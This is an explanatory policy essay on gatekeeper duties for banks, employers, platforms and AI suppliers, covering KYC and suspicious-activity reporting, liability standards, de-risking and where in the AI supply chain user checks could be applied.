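# Gatekeeper duties: making banks, employers, platforms and AI suppliers enforce rules on access

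## What a gatekeeper duty is, and who stands between an AI model and its user

A gatekeeper duty legally requires a firm to help prevent someone else from breaking a rule, by checking, reporting or refusing that person. Banks have such duties under anti-money-laundering laws, employers under immigration law, and online platforms under rules about what their users post and sell. Lawmakers and researchers have begun to ask which AI suppliers should have them too.

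Suppose someone in the United States wants a bank account, a job and a subscription to an AI model. Before opening the account, the bank must collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number, which for a foreigner can be a passport number, under *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality* requires the employer to attest, under penalty of perjury, that it has examined documents showing who the new worker is and that the worker may take the job. A US passport proves both, as does a driver's licence together with a social security card.

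An AI company may also ask for identification. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for Anthropic's Claude models, some users must show a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. The legal basis for these requests is less clear than for those of the clerk and the manager, whose employers are obliged to ask by statute or regulation. Anthropic cites the prevention of abuse, its own usage policies and "legal obligations", without naming a statute. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson in June 2026, the company asks only a small subset of users, whose accounts it has flagged but not banned.

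### What sets the duty apart

In *Gatekeepers*, the classic account of the idea, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have been able to prevent. Direct regulation targets the wrongdoer, so a money launderer faces prosecution for laundering. The bank's duty is separate from that crime. A bank can breach its duty by keeping poor records even if no customer launders money, and a launderer who deceives a careful bank is still guilty.

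Employers are a less clear case, because an employer who knowingly hires an unauthorised worker commits an offence of its own. But the purpose is the same, since the underlying rule concerns who may work in the country and the employer's part is to check.

A gatekeeper duty differs from liability for one's own product. A carmaker is liable for faulty brakes because it built them, and it needs to know nothing about the driver. A gatekeeper has to act because of the person who wants to use its service, even if the service itself is flawless. A law that makes an AI developer test its model for dangerous abilities therefore regulates a product, while a law that forbids the developer to serve certain people makes it a gatekeeper.

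European competition law uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense. A note published by the OECD explains that gatekeeper power triggers obligations under the Digital Markets Act, which are meant to make digital markets fairer and more open to competitors. The Act restrains powerful platforms for the benefit of the businesses and people who depend on them. It does not require the platforms to police others, although one company can be a gatekeeper in both senses.

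Gatekeepers also differ in how much power they hold over the people they check. *The New Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article by the law professor Rory Van Loo, contrasts the accountant who audits a company with the large firm that must police its business partners. If the accountant withholds a signature, the client can hire another accountant, but the large firm may ruin a partner by refusing to deal with it. A bank or an AI supplier has the same kind of power over its customers as the large firm has over its partners. Each is an intermediary, a firm that stands between the rule-maker and the people the rule targets, and whose service those people need.

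### The four acts

A gatekeeper duty can require a firm to identify a person, screen them against a rule, monitor and report what they do, and refuse them service. American banks must do all of these.

Banks identify customers through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who the customer is, who controls the customer, and what the service is for. The bank's procedures must let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, but it need not be certain. A company can hide the person behind it, so the check also covers the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Banks must screen both the company and its beneficial owner to make sure neither is on a blacklist, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology.

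Gatekeepers need a rule to screen people against, and some rules are easier to apply than others. A bank compares names with government lists of known or suspected terrorists. An employer checks documents against the categories of people who are allowed to work. Both tasks are mostly clerical. Screening for an intention to misuse an AI model would be much harder, because identity documents don't show what a person intends.

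The Code of Federal Regulations also requires banks to monitor accounts after opening them and to file a confidential suspicious activity report with the authorities when a transaction looks criminal. Employers have a lighter duty after hiring. They must keep the verification form for three years after hiring or one year after the job ends, whichever is later, and show it to inspectors on request. They may not keep employing someone they know to be unauthorised, but the statute's verification procedure does not require them to monitor workers the way banks monitor payments.

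Finally, gatekeepers can limit access without refusing it entirely. A bank's written procedures must cover when not to open an account, what a customer may do while a check is under way, and when to close the account after a failed check. The equivalent for AI suppliers is tiered access, which gives ordinary users a restricted model and vetted users more of its abilities. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers, describes how the developer, or an outside body that accredits experts, might verify an organisation's legal status, assess its security practices and check the backgrounds of the staff who would use the model. For riskier models, it suggests providing access through secured terminals in controlled buildings.

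The penalty for failing a gatekeeper duty depends on the regime. Employers can be fined for poor checks as well as for hiring unauthorised workers. *Top 5 Things Employers Should Know*, from the law firm Quarles, puts the fine for knowingly hiring or keeping an unauthorised worker at $716 to $28,619 per worker. A faulty form costs $288 to $2,861, even if the worker was entitled to the job. In 2026 the immigration enforcement agency ICE also withdrew the period in which employers could correct small errors, such as a missing birth date, according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Raises the Stakes for Employers' I-9 Compliance Failures* (2026).

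The law may offer a safe harbour, a rule that frees a firm from liability if it follows set steps. The employment statute comes close to providing one. An employer who accepts a document that "reasonably appears on its face to be genuine" meets the requirement to examine documents, and one who follows the verification rules in good faith has a defence against the charge of knowingly hiring an unauthorised worker.

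### Enforcement by many hands

No immigration service could place an officer in every hiring office, so a gatekeeper duty makes each firm apply the public rule to the people it deals with, largely at its own expense, while the state inspects the firms. Enforcement is thus distributed across a very large number of small private decisions instead of a few public ones. Van Loo sees the appeal for regulators short of money and staff, and notes that conscripting businesses proved crucial to introducing the personal income tax. He also warns of a wide area of unaccountable authority, since courts seldom review this kind of enforcement and the public has little say in how it works. He declines to endorse the model because he considers it too new and too little studied.

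American banks each write identification procedures to suit their own size, customers and assessment of risk, so two banks can treat the same applicant differently. A bank may also rely on a check made by another regulated institution, provided that institution certifies its programme every year, so one institution's mistake can carry over to another. Excluded people need only one supplier that does not check, and their movement to such a supplier, called displacement, limits what any single gatekeeper can achieve.

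Gatekeeper duties also harm people who have broken no rule. A false refusal turns away someone the rule allows. In de-risking, a firm drops a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than serving them earns.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a gatekeeper has wrongly refused someone. Meduza reported in *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) that several Claude users complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned them right after they uploaded Russian passports. One of them lived in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. Anthropic's published policy lists supported countries and does not mention citizenship, but the company had not commented and nobody had confirmed the cause. The bans may have been errors, or Anthropic may have been correctly applying some other rule.

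### From the chip to the user

Firms at several points in the AI supply chain can perform the same acts, but they differ greatly in how much they can see of the user. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They found a network in which one company often has several roles, such as a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. A straight line from chip to user simplifies this network, but it is good enough for showing where a duty falls.

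The chain between an AI model and its user starts with the companies that design and make AI chips, such as NVIDIA and TSMC. A chip seller knows who placed the order, but after an ordinary sale it cannot see or stop what the buyer runs on the chips. Its main way to enforce a rule is therefore to refuse the next order. Researchers have proposed putting controls in the chips themselves, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) builds on an earlier taxonomy of twenty hardware-level mechanisms.

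The cloud provider, which rents out computing power, comes next. It knows its customers and how much computing each one uses, and reporting AI use per customer would take no extra effort, according to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models. It can also remove a whole model from use by shutting down the machines that run it, but it cannot easily disable just one dangerous feature, which the framework treats as something only the developer can do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares these providers to banks, which check their customers, and points out that far fewer firms can support frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) than can open a bank account.

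The developer trains the model. If it also runs the model on computers it owns or rents, it handles every request and answer, and can close an account, block certain kinds of request or withdraw the model.

However, many customers reach the model through another company. A reseller may offer it on its own cloud, as Microsoft does with the French company Mistral's model Mistral Large. Other firms build a model into their own product, as the language-learning company Duolingo has done with OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) explains that in such cases both the application's maker and the model's host receive usage data, although users and application makers often expect the host to respect their privacy. An app store has a record of which account downloaded an application and can remove the application from sale, but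 it does not normally see what people type into the application.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital or a law firm. It knows who its staff are and what jobs they are doing, and it can take the tool away from any of them. The end user knows the purpose of a request better than anyone upstream but controls only their own use. Beyond the user there may be someone whom *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the recipient, who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it.

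Each firm between an AI model and its user generally sees and controls only the components it manages, according to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). A duty on cloud providers would reach many users through a few firms, but those firms know little about those users. Deployers know far more about each user, but there are a great many deployers to supervise.

### Access through an API, and open weights

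How much a developer can do depends on how it releases the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, distinguishes providers that release complete models from those that allow only restricted access through an API. An API lets a customer's software use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so the supplier can check the account behind every request and refuse to answer.

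An open-weight model has no such point, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's service. The cloud provider can still intervene if the user rents a server to run the model, but nobody upstream can if the user runs it on privately owned hardware. Ansari notes that fine-tuning, or further training a finished model on new data, can also remove the model's built-in safeguards, though controls on an outside platform may survive.

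API access does not make the gate secure either. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing a model while it is in use, and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production. But they are ready only when the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium capability, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state. Checks are also harder to apply to a model in service than to large training jobs, which involve a few identifiable clients, because the model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them written by other programs.

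Even so, the developer that runs a model is the obvious firm to apply a rule about who may use it. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by shutting both off for every customer, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It also asked Amazon's cloud unit, which resold the models, to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC. The order named one firm, but it also affected customers further down the supply chain whom it did not exclude.

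Most frontier AI laws are closer to product regulation than to gatekeeper duties, because they mainly require a developer to examine and report on its own model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York statutes bind only developers, while the Illinois statute also places duties on outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models apply to the models' providers, with light transparency duties for firms that fine-tune them. California's S.B. 1047 would also have required customer checks from developers and from the operators of the computing clusters they train on, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no comparable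 duty on computing operators in the state bills that followed.

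## When a duty on a third party works, and when it makes firms refuse too many people

How much a firm can see of its customers is only one consideration in deciding whether the state should make the firm check them. In 1986 Kraakman set out four conditions that a case should meet before the law penalises a firm for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. Other lawyers and economists have since studied how such penalties affect the firm's innocent customers.

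### Kraakman's four conditions

The misconduct must first be serious and hard to deter with any penalty the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's conditions and applies them to the internet, where people could do considerable harm at a distance and were hard to identify. In 1997 the US Congress made it a crime to wilfully share copyrighted works online, even without profit, but did not increase enforcement funding to match, and copying did not fall back to its earlier level. Penalties also fail when the wrongdoer is too poor to pay them. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, therefore consider customers' wealth when they ask whether a manufacturer, such as a gun maker, should pay for harm its customers do.

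Kraakman's second condition is that the market gives the firm too little reason to act without a legal duty. *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, argues that contracts alone should often give certifiers, who vouch for a product's quality to buyers, enough reason to screen accurately. Platforms have less reason to act, according to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025). They make money from users' engagement, including engagement with bad actors, and many of the victims are outside the platform's network, so the platform loses nothing when they suffer.

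The third condition is that the firm can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers they could use. File sharing shows how a duty can fail this condition. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people exchange copyrighted files. Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer versions often had no central website or service to shut down. An open-weight model on a privately owned computer doesn't depend on a central service either.

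Finally, the law must be able to get the firm to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The operator of an online bulletin board can delete a message in seconds, but to police defamation it would have to find out whether the message is true. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a firm's policing can make it harder for everyone else to deal with the firm.

These conditions are demanding, and Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, doubts that anyone can convince a sceptical lawmaker that a given duty meets them. Because a gatekeeper duty supplements the penalties on wrongdoers and their companies, its supporters have to show that the combination deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives, and the evidence for this seldom exists.

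### Bouncers, chaperones and enforcer-firms

Kraakman compared some gatekeepers to bouncers and others to chaperones. A bouncer turns people away on a simple ground, such as a name on a list. A chaperone has a long and close relationship with a client, as an accountant or lawyer often does, and uses it to watch and influence the client's conduct. The bouncer's check takes little effort, but it catches only people who are visibly disqualified when they seek access. A chaperone can also catch a client who turns to fraud years later, but has to understand the client's business to do so.

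Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, explains that an auditor or lawyer who cannot get a client to correct a false statement may resign and keep the reason confidential, whereas a whistleblower tells the authorities or the public. Banks have to fill all three roles.

Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* uses the term "enforcer-firms" for large companies that supervise their business partners. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices. The Food and Drug Administration expects drug companies such as Pfizer to make sure that outside laboratories follow the agency's safety guidelines. The firms do this largely through contracts that let them inspect the partner, and they must pressure or punish a partner that breaks the law.

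Political scientists describe these arrangements more generally. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) note that scholars usually treat regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a target. They add a third party, the intermediary, which may monitor the target but may also supply expertise, give the regulator feedback or build trust between the two. Their follow-up, *Enriching the RIT framework*, emphasises that intermediaries pursue their own goals, and that it matters who selects them and how. For example, companies choose their auditors and customers choose their banks, so auditors and banks depend for their income on those they are supposed to check.

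### Why a firm refuses a whole group

Such a firm has to weigh the income from a customer against the risk of a fine. Suppose a bank earns $100 a year from each customer in some group and spends $60 checking each one. If a customer breaks the rule and the authorities find out, the bank pays a $1 million fine, however careful it was. One customer in 20,000 breaks the rule, and the authorities find half of the breaches. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to an employer, a platform or an AI supplier.

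The expected fine per customer is the chance of a breach, times the chance that the authorities find it, times the fine:

1/20,000 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $25

The bank therefore expects to keep $15 a year from each customer ($100 − $60 − $25), and serves the group. If the risk doubles to 1 in 10,000, the expected fine rises to $50 and the bank expects to lose $10 a year on each customer. It then refuses the whole group, although 99.99% of the people in it are innocent. The bank breaks even at a risk of 1 in 12,500.

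The bank's decision is rational because it pays for admitting an offender but loses only its own profit when it refuses an innocent person. Suppose 10,000 people would each lose $300 a year without an account. If the bank refuses them all, together they lose $3 million a year, while the bank saves $100,000. Even if the one breach it avoids would have done $1 million of damage, the refusals cost society more than they save.

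Banks refuse customers with small accounts first. At the original risk of 1 in 20,000, the bank loses $5 a year on a customer who brings in $80 a year instead of $100, so it refuses that customer too. De-risking can therefore exclude people who are poorer than other customers but no more likely to break the rule, even if the bank is not prejudiced against them.

The bank could also raise its price. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, warns that this may drive out only the law-abiding clients. In the example, an extra $10 a year would let the bank break even at the higher risk. But a money launderer who expects to make thousands will pay it, while some honest customers will not. If half of the honest customers leave, about one in 5,000 of the remaining customers is an offender, the expected fine rises to $100, and the bank needs an extra $60 instead of $10. More honest customers then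 leave, and eventually the bank may close the service.

Hamdani recognises that greater liability also leads the firm to monitor its clients and stop their misconduct. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends on how well the firm can tell one client from another. Hay and Spier found related problems when a manufacturer must pay damages that its customers cannot afford. If customers differ in wealth, some inefficiently subsidise others, and the manufacturer adds more safety features than are worth having.

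### Four standards of liability

The bank in the example is under strict liability, meaning that it pays for every discovered breach regardless of its own conduct. A rational firm then counts the full expected fine as a cost of doing business. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, surveys research on strict liability for companies whose employees do harm. The main advantage of strict liability is that the company does not take on too much risky business, because it bears the cost. The company also has a reason to try any precaution that works, including ones a court would not think to require.

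But strict liability can discourage monitoring, a problem that Kraakman credits the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen with identifying. A company that looks for misconduct may prevent some of it, but it also creates evidence of the rest. Suppose monitoring accounts cuts the bank's breaches from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the records also lead the authorities to every remaining breach, instead of half of them, the expected fine is still $50, and the bank has had to pay for the monitoring.

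Under a negligence standard, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Kraakman calls this a natural solution to the monitoring problem, since a firm that has taken reasonable steps no longer has to fear what it finds. If a court would accept the $60 check as reasonable care, the expected fine disappears and the bank makes $40 on every customer. It would also serve a group in which one customer in 100 broke the rule, because others would bear the harm. Kraakman considers this an important drawback, since negligence rules do not limit how much risky business a firm takes on.

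The standard must also be clear. If the bank thinks a court would wrongly find it careless in one case out of five, it still faces an expected fine of $10 per customer when the risk is 1 in 10,000. As courts become less predictable, negligence gets closer to strict liability and the bank refuses more people.

A law may instead make the firm liable only if it had actual knowledge of the breach. The cheapest response is then to avoid finding out, which Tuch calls a "head-in-the-sand" approach. Once somebody complains, however, the firm can no longer say it didn't know. A platform that earns a fraction of a cent from a post has little reason to check whether the complaint is true when it can delete the post.

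Two American defamation cases from the early internet show how a court can make it legally risky for a service to check what its users post. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookseller. CompuServe was therefore liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory, a standard somewhat stricter than actual knowledge. It won because the court believed, wrongly, that it could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, because Prodigy had presented itself as a family service and removed objectionable messages. Prodigy was worse off for having moderated its service, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive. Congress overrode that ruling by statute the following year.

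The fourth possibility is a duty to follow a set procedure, with a penalty for skipping a step. US employers have this kind of duty when they examine a new worker's documents. A rational firm completes and records every step but does nothing more, even when it could easily catch more offenders. Whether the rule works therefore depends on how good the procedure is and whether the regulator updates it when offenders learn to pass it.

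Lawmakers can combine these standards. Kraakman describes regimes he developed with Arlen that use negligence to make a firm monitor and keep some strict liability for the remaining harm. In the example, the law could fine a bank $1 million for a breach if it had not monitored the account and $200,000 if it had. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a bank that monitors faces an expected fine of $20. It can afford to serve the group and still has a reason to prevent breaches.

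Spier and Van Loo draw a similar lesson from American debates about platforms, where judges and lawmakers feared that liability would lead firms to innovate less or scale back their services. They argue that lawmakers should take these chilling effects into account when setting the standard and the size of the damages, but shouldn't reject liability altogether because of them. The bank's figures support this, since any fine below $800,000 would make the group profitable again at the higher risk and still give the bank a reason to take care. But a lawmaker would have to know the bank's costs and the rate of offending to calculate that limit, and both differ between firms.

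### Three ways to reduce refusals

The following table shows what three other changes do to the bank's decision. All amounts are per customer per year.

| Case | Income | Check | Expected fine | Result | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Risk of 1 in 20,000 | $100 | $60 | $25 | +$15 | Serves the group |
| Risk of 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $60 | $50 | −$10 | Refuses the group |
| Higher risk, with a safe harbour | $100 | $60 | $0 | +$40 | Serves the group |
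| Higher risk, with a cheaper check | $100 | $45 | $50 | +$5 | Serves the group |
| Higher risk, with a duty to serve | $100 | $60 | $50 | −$10 | Must serve at a loss |

A safe harbour has the largest effect because it removes the fine for any bank that follows the required steps. Even if the steps cost another $30 per customer, the bank would still make $10. As with any set procedure, the drawback is that the bank then earns as much from a dangerous group as from a safe one.

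Safe harbours are also hard to draw up. Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels propose requiring gatekeepers in the securities market to report any suspicion about a client, and protecting those that do so in good faith from later lawsuits. Tuch shows the difficulty with the example of an underwriter, a bank that helps a company sell its securities to the public. If courts read the protection narrowly, the underwriter must report its suspicion and then investigate more thoroughly than before, because the report proves that it had seen warning signs. If they read it broadly, the underwriter can report and stop looking. Tuch still supports the proposal, partly because a duty that begins at mere suspicion is harder to dodge. But with such a low threshold, firms may protect themselves by reporting almost everything, as the economist Előd Takáts has modelled for banks.

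A cheaper check lets firms accept customers they would otherwise refuse, without weakening the penalty. Spier and Van Loo expect automated monitoring to make it more feasible for platforms to prevent harm. A more accurate check can also help, even if it costs more. If a better check halved the breaches among accepted customers, the expected fine would fall back to $25, and the bank could spend up to $75 on each customer without losing money.

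Accuracy matters most when it lets the bank stop treating everyone in the group alike. Suppose a quick preliminary test picks out 100 people from a group of 10,000, and the one future offender is always among them. The bank can refuse those 100 and serve the other 9,900, which cuts false refusals from 9,999 to 99. It would make money even if the test cost $39 per person. No real test is this reliable, but a weaker one could still let the bank serve most of the group.

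A duty to serve forbids the bank to refuse people whom the rule allows. The duty works only if refusing a customer costs the bank more than serving one, so in the example the expected penalty for a wrongful refusal has to exceed $10. The bank can recover the $100,000 it loses on a group of 10,000 from its other customers, at about ten cents each if it has a million of them. However, it may try to get rid of the group quietly, through long delays or repeated requests for documents, which regulators would find harder to prove than an outright refusal. Combining the duty with a safe harbour removes much of that temptation, because the bank then makes money on the customers it has to accept.

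### The firm's conflict of interest

A bank that refuses thousands of innocent people because of expected fines may still keep a client it knows is guilty. If the bank knows that a client is breaking the rule, the expected fine is half of $1 million, or $500,000. A client who brings in $2 million a year is still worth keeping, unless the law punishes knowing assistance much more severely. Gatekeepers may therefore be too strict with small customers and too lenient with large ones.

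One of the oldest objections to gatekeeper duties is that lawyers, auditors and investment banks depend financially on the clients they must watch. Van Loo replies that policymakers can choose a stronger gatekeeper, one that pays the businesses it polices, as Citibank pays call centres. This reply applies only partly to banks and AI suppliers, because their customers pay them. Losing a very large customer matters to such a firm, although losing a small one hardly does.

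Gadinis and Mangels would deal with the conflict by requiring gatekeepers to report early, before a close relationship with the client leads them to go along with its wrongdoing. Tuch suggests that gatekeepers working on the same transaction should also share information with one another, because each may have too little of the evidence to suspect wrongdoing.

Cunningham would add rewards to the threat of liability, because that threat can make professionals refuse useful work. Auditors have long resisted committing to look for fraud, partly because showing that they can find it would expose them to lawsuits when they miss it. Cunningham cites psychological evidence that positive incentives may work better than threats, but he offers a general framework and some illustrations, not a complete scheme. Rewards could make over-refusal worse if the state paid a firm for each suspect it turned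 away and charged it nothing for mistaken refusals.

### Private power

The other main objection is about who should make these decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spider-Man Principle* argues that great responsibility brings great power. If the law holds a landlord, a phone company or a credit card company responsible for what its customers do, that business gains both a reason and an excuse to control them.

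Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, adds that private gatekeepers are not agents of the state and are not bound by the norms of professionalism and public service that usually apply to public institutions. She also criticises the traditional theory for focusing on the misconduct of the people at the gate and paying very little attention to their rights. She proposes that a gatekeeper's human rights responsibilities should grow with its control over public debate. Someone who moderates comments on a family blog would have none, while a search engine or an internet provider would have many.

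Van Loo accepts that enforcer-firms lack transparency and public involvement, but gives two reasons they may be more accountable than older gatekeepers. Many sell directly to consumers, so they may respond to public concern more readily than an auditor would. Regulators also already supervise these firms, which is easier than starting to supervise a new category of firms.

The second reason depends on how well firms are supervised. Kristin Hickman, who reviewed Van Loo's article for Jotwell in 2020, notes that Goldman Sachs employed twice as many compliance staff as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and that Facebook's compliance reviewers far outnumbered the entire staff of its main regulator, the Federal Trade Commission. She also relays Van Loo's concerns that firms may shirk or merely tick boxes, and finds little evidence on whether enforcer-firms are effective or efficient. The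 first reason is of little help to people whom a firm has already refused, because they are no longer its customers and cannot take their business elsewhere if its competitors have made the same calculation.

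## How banks check customers and report suspicions, and what this catches

US banks have had gatekeeper duties since 1970, and auditors, economists and the banks themselves have tried to measure the results. The bank rules are also the usual model for proposals to make cloud providers check their customers.

### The laws behind the checks

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 lets the US Treasury require banks to keep records and report certain transactions. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that shares them with investigators. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the main triggers. A bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, adding together smaller ones that the same person makes in a day. It must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason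 to suspect that they involve a crime or an attempt to evade the Act. The same applies if a transaction makes no sense for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The duty to report suspicions came later than the duty to report cash. Congress made money laundering a federal crime in 1986, and in 1992 it authorised the Treasury to require reports of suspicious transactions. The USA Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, overhauled banks' role in fighting money laundering (Berry, 2026, *The 9/11 attacks marked a sea change in bank regulation*). The customer identification rule comes from Section 326 of that Act. In 2016 FinCEN added a rule on beneficial owners, which banks have had to follow since 2018.

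Other countries have similar laws because of the Financial Action Task Force, a body that the G7 governments set up in 1989. In its forty recommendations, the task force tells countries to make banks identify customers and their beneficial owners, report suspicions, and keep those reports secret from the customer. The recommendations are not a treaty, but the task force inspects each country's system and publishes a list of those that fall short. Foreign banks are then warier of banks in the listed countries.

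### A company opens an account

Suppose a small company that imports restaurant equipment wants an account at a US bank. Ana manages the company and owns 60% of it, Ben owns 30% and Carl owns 10%. The bank first collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number, and checks that the company exists, for example by looking at its certificate of incorporation.

Next the bank identifies the beneficial owners. The 2016 rule defines these as everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, plus one person with significant responsibility for managing it. Ana and Ben must therefore give their details, while Carl remains unknown to the bank. The bank has to verify Ana's and Ben's identities, but it can normally take the company's word that they are the owners. A criminal can exploit this by persuading a cousin with a clean record to pose as the owner.

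A national register of company owners would have given banks and investigators a record to compare with the company's answer. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, but a FinCEN rule of March 2025 exempted about 99% of companies from it, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption of US companies permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only about owners who are not American.

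The bank also checks the company and its owners against the Treasury's sanctions lists. This duty comes from separate laws, under which liability is close to strict. The Treasury can impose a civil penalty on a bank even if it didn't know it was dealing with a listed person. Many people share a name with someone on a list, so bank staff have to compare birth dates and addresses before dismissing a match.

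Finally, the bank gives the company a risk rating, based on its business, the countries it trades with and how it expects to use the account. Ana says the company will receive about $40,000 a month, nearly all by card and bank transfer. The bank rates it as medium risk because the company pays suppliers abroad. A higher rating would mean more questions at the start and closer monitoring afterwards.

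### From an alert to a report

Six months later the company starts depositing $9,500 in cash three times a week. No single deposit requires a cash report, but the bank's software raises an alert because the company said it would handle little cash and the amounts fall just below the reporting threshold. Splitting up cash to avoid a report is a crime, even if the money was earned legally.

An analyst then looks at the account and may ask Ana where the money comes from. If the company has opened a market stall and its insurer covers no more than $10,000 in the till, the analyst can close the alert. Most alerts end this way. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

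If Ana has no good explanation, the bank has 30 days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The report names the people involved and describes what happened. Regulators used to encourage banks to write down their reasons when they decided not to report, but said in 2025 guidance that banks need not do so, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*.

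The bank may not tell Ana about the report, or reveal anything that would show it exists. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, explains that a warning could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the staff who file. The ban doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the bank can discuss the deposits with Ana, ask where the cash came from, and tell her that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. The regulators accept that a customer may well guess from such a conversation that a report exists.

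A bank that files a report does not have to close the account, and investigators sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch it. But banks do close accounts after filing reports, sometimes when the customer has done nothing wrong.

The law also protects the bank from a lawsuit by Ana over the report. The bank therefore loses little more than the time it takes to write a needless report, but it can be fined for failing to file a necessary one. Ana may never learn about the report and has no practical way to correct it.

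### Why investigators don't need a warrant

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police normally need a warrant to read the papers in someone's home. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act against a challenge from bankers, a bank customer and a civil liberties group. It held that making a bank keep records is not a search, and that the cash reports were reasonable. Two justices in the majority warned that extending the reporting rules significantly would raise substantial constitutional questions.

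Two years later the Court decided *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of running an unlicensed whiskey distillery had used subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, without telling him. The Court ruled that Miller had no protected privacy interest in these records, because they belonged to the banks and he had taken the risk that bank employees would pass on information he gave them voluntarily.

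The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that customers share their records voluntarily, because it is hard to live or do business without a bank account. Congress responded to *Miller* in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which usually requires federal agencies to notify customers when seeking their bank records, but the Act exempts the reports that banks must file. In 2018 the Court declined to apply the same reasoning to mobile phone location records but left *Miller* in force.

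As a result, the state holds a very large database about people it has never accused of anything. FinCEN says 464 agencies have access to its search tool. According to FedScoop, the Treasury's inspector general found that FinCEN had failed to meet several data protection requirements in managing the reports. In November 2026 an intruder gained access to some of FinCEN's systems. When Otto (2026) reported the incident in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, the bureau had not said whether the intruder took or altered any data. FinCEN gave affected banks until 30 December to file late reports (Constantin, 2026, *FinCEN hack*).

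### How much investigators use the reports

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, by FinCEN's count. They also filed 21.5 million cash reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of these, and other firms, such as casinos and brokerages, filed the rest.

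Investigators often consult the reports. In fiscal 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, searched the database in 94% of their cases. In 88.6% of the cases they opened, a bank or another firm had filed at least one report on the main subject. But such a report may not have helped, since it could have been a routine cash report or contained nothing new. A better measure is how often reports start cases. That year, 11.7% of new IRS criminal investigations began with a report, and in nine out of ten of those it was a suspicious activity report.

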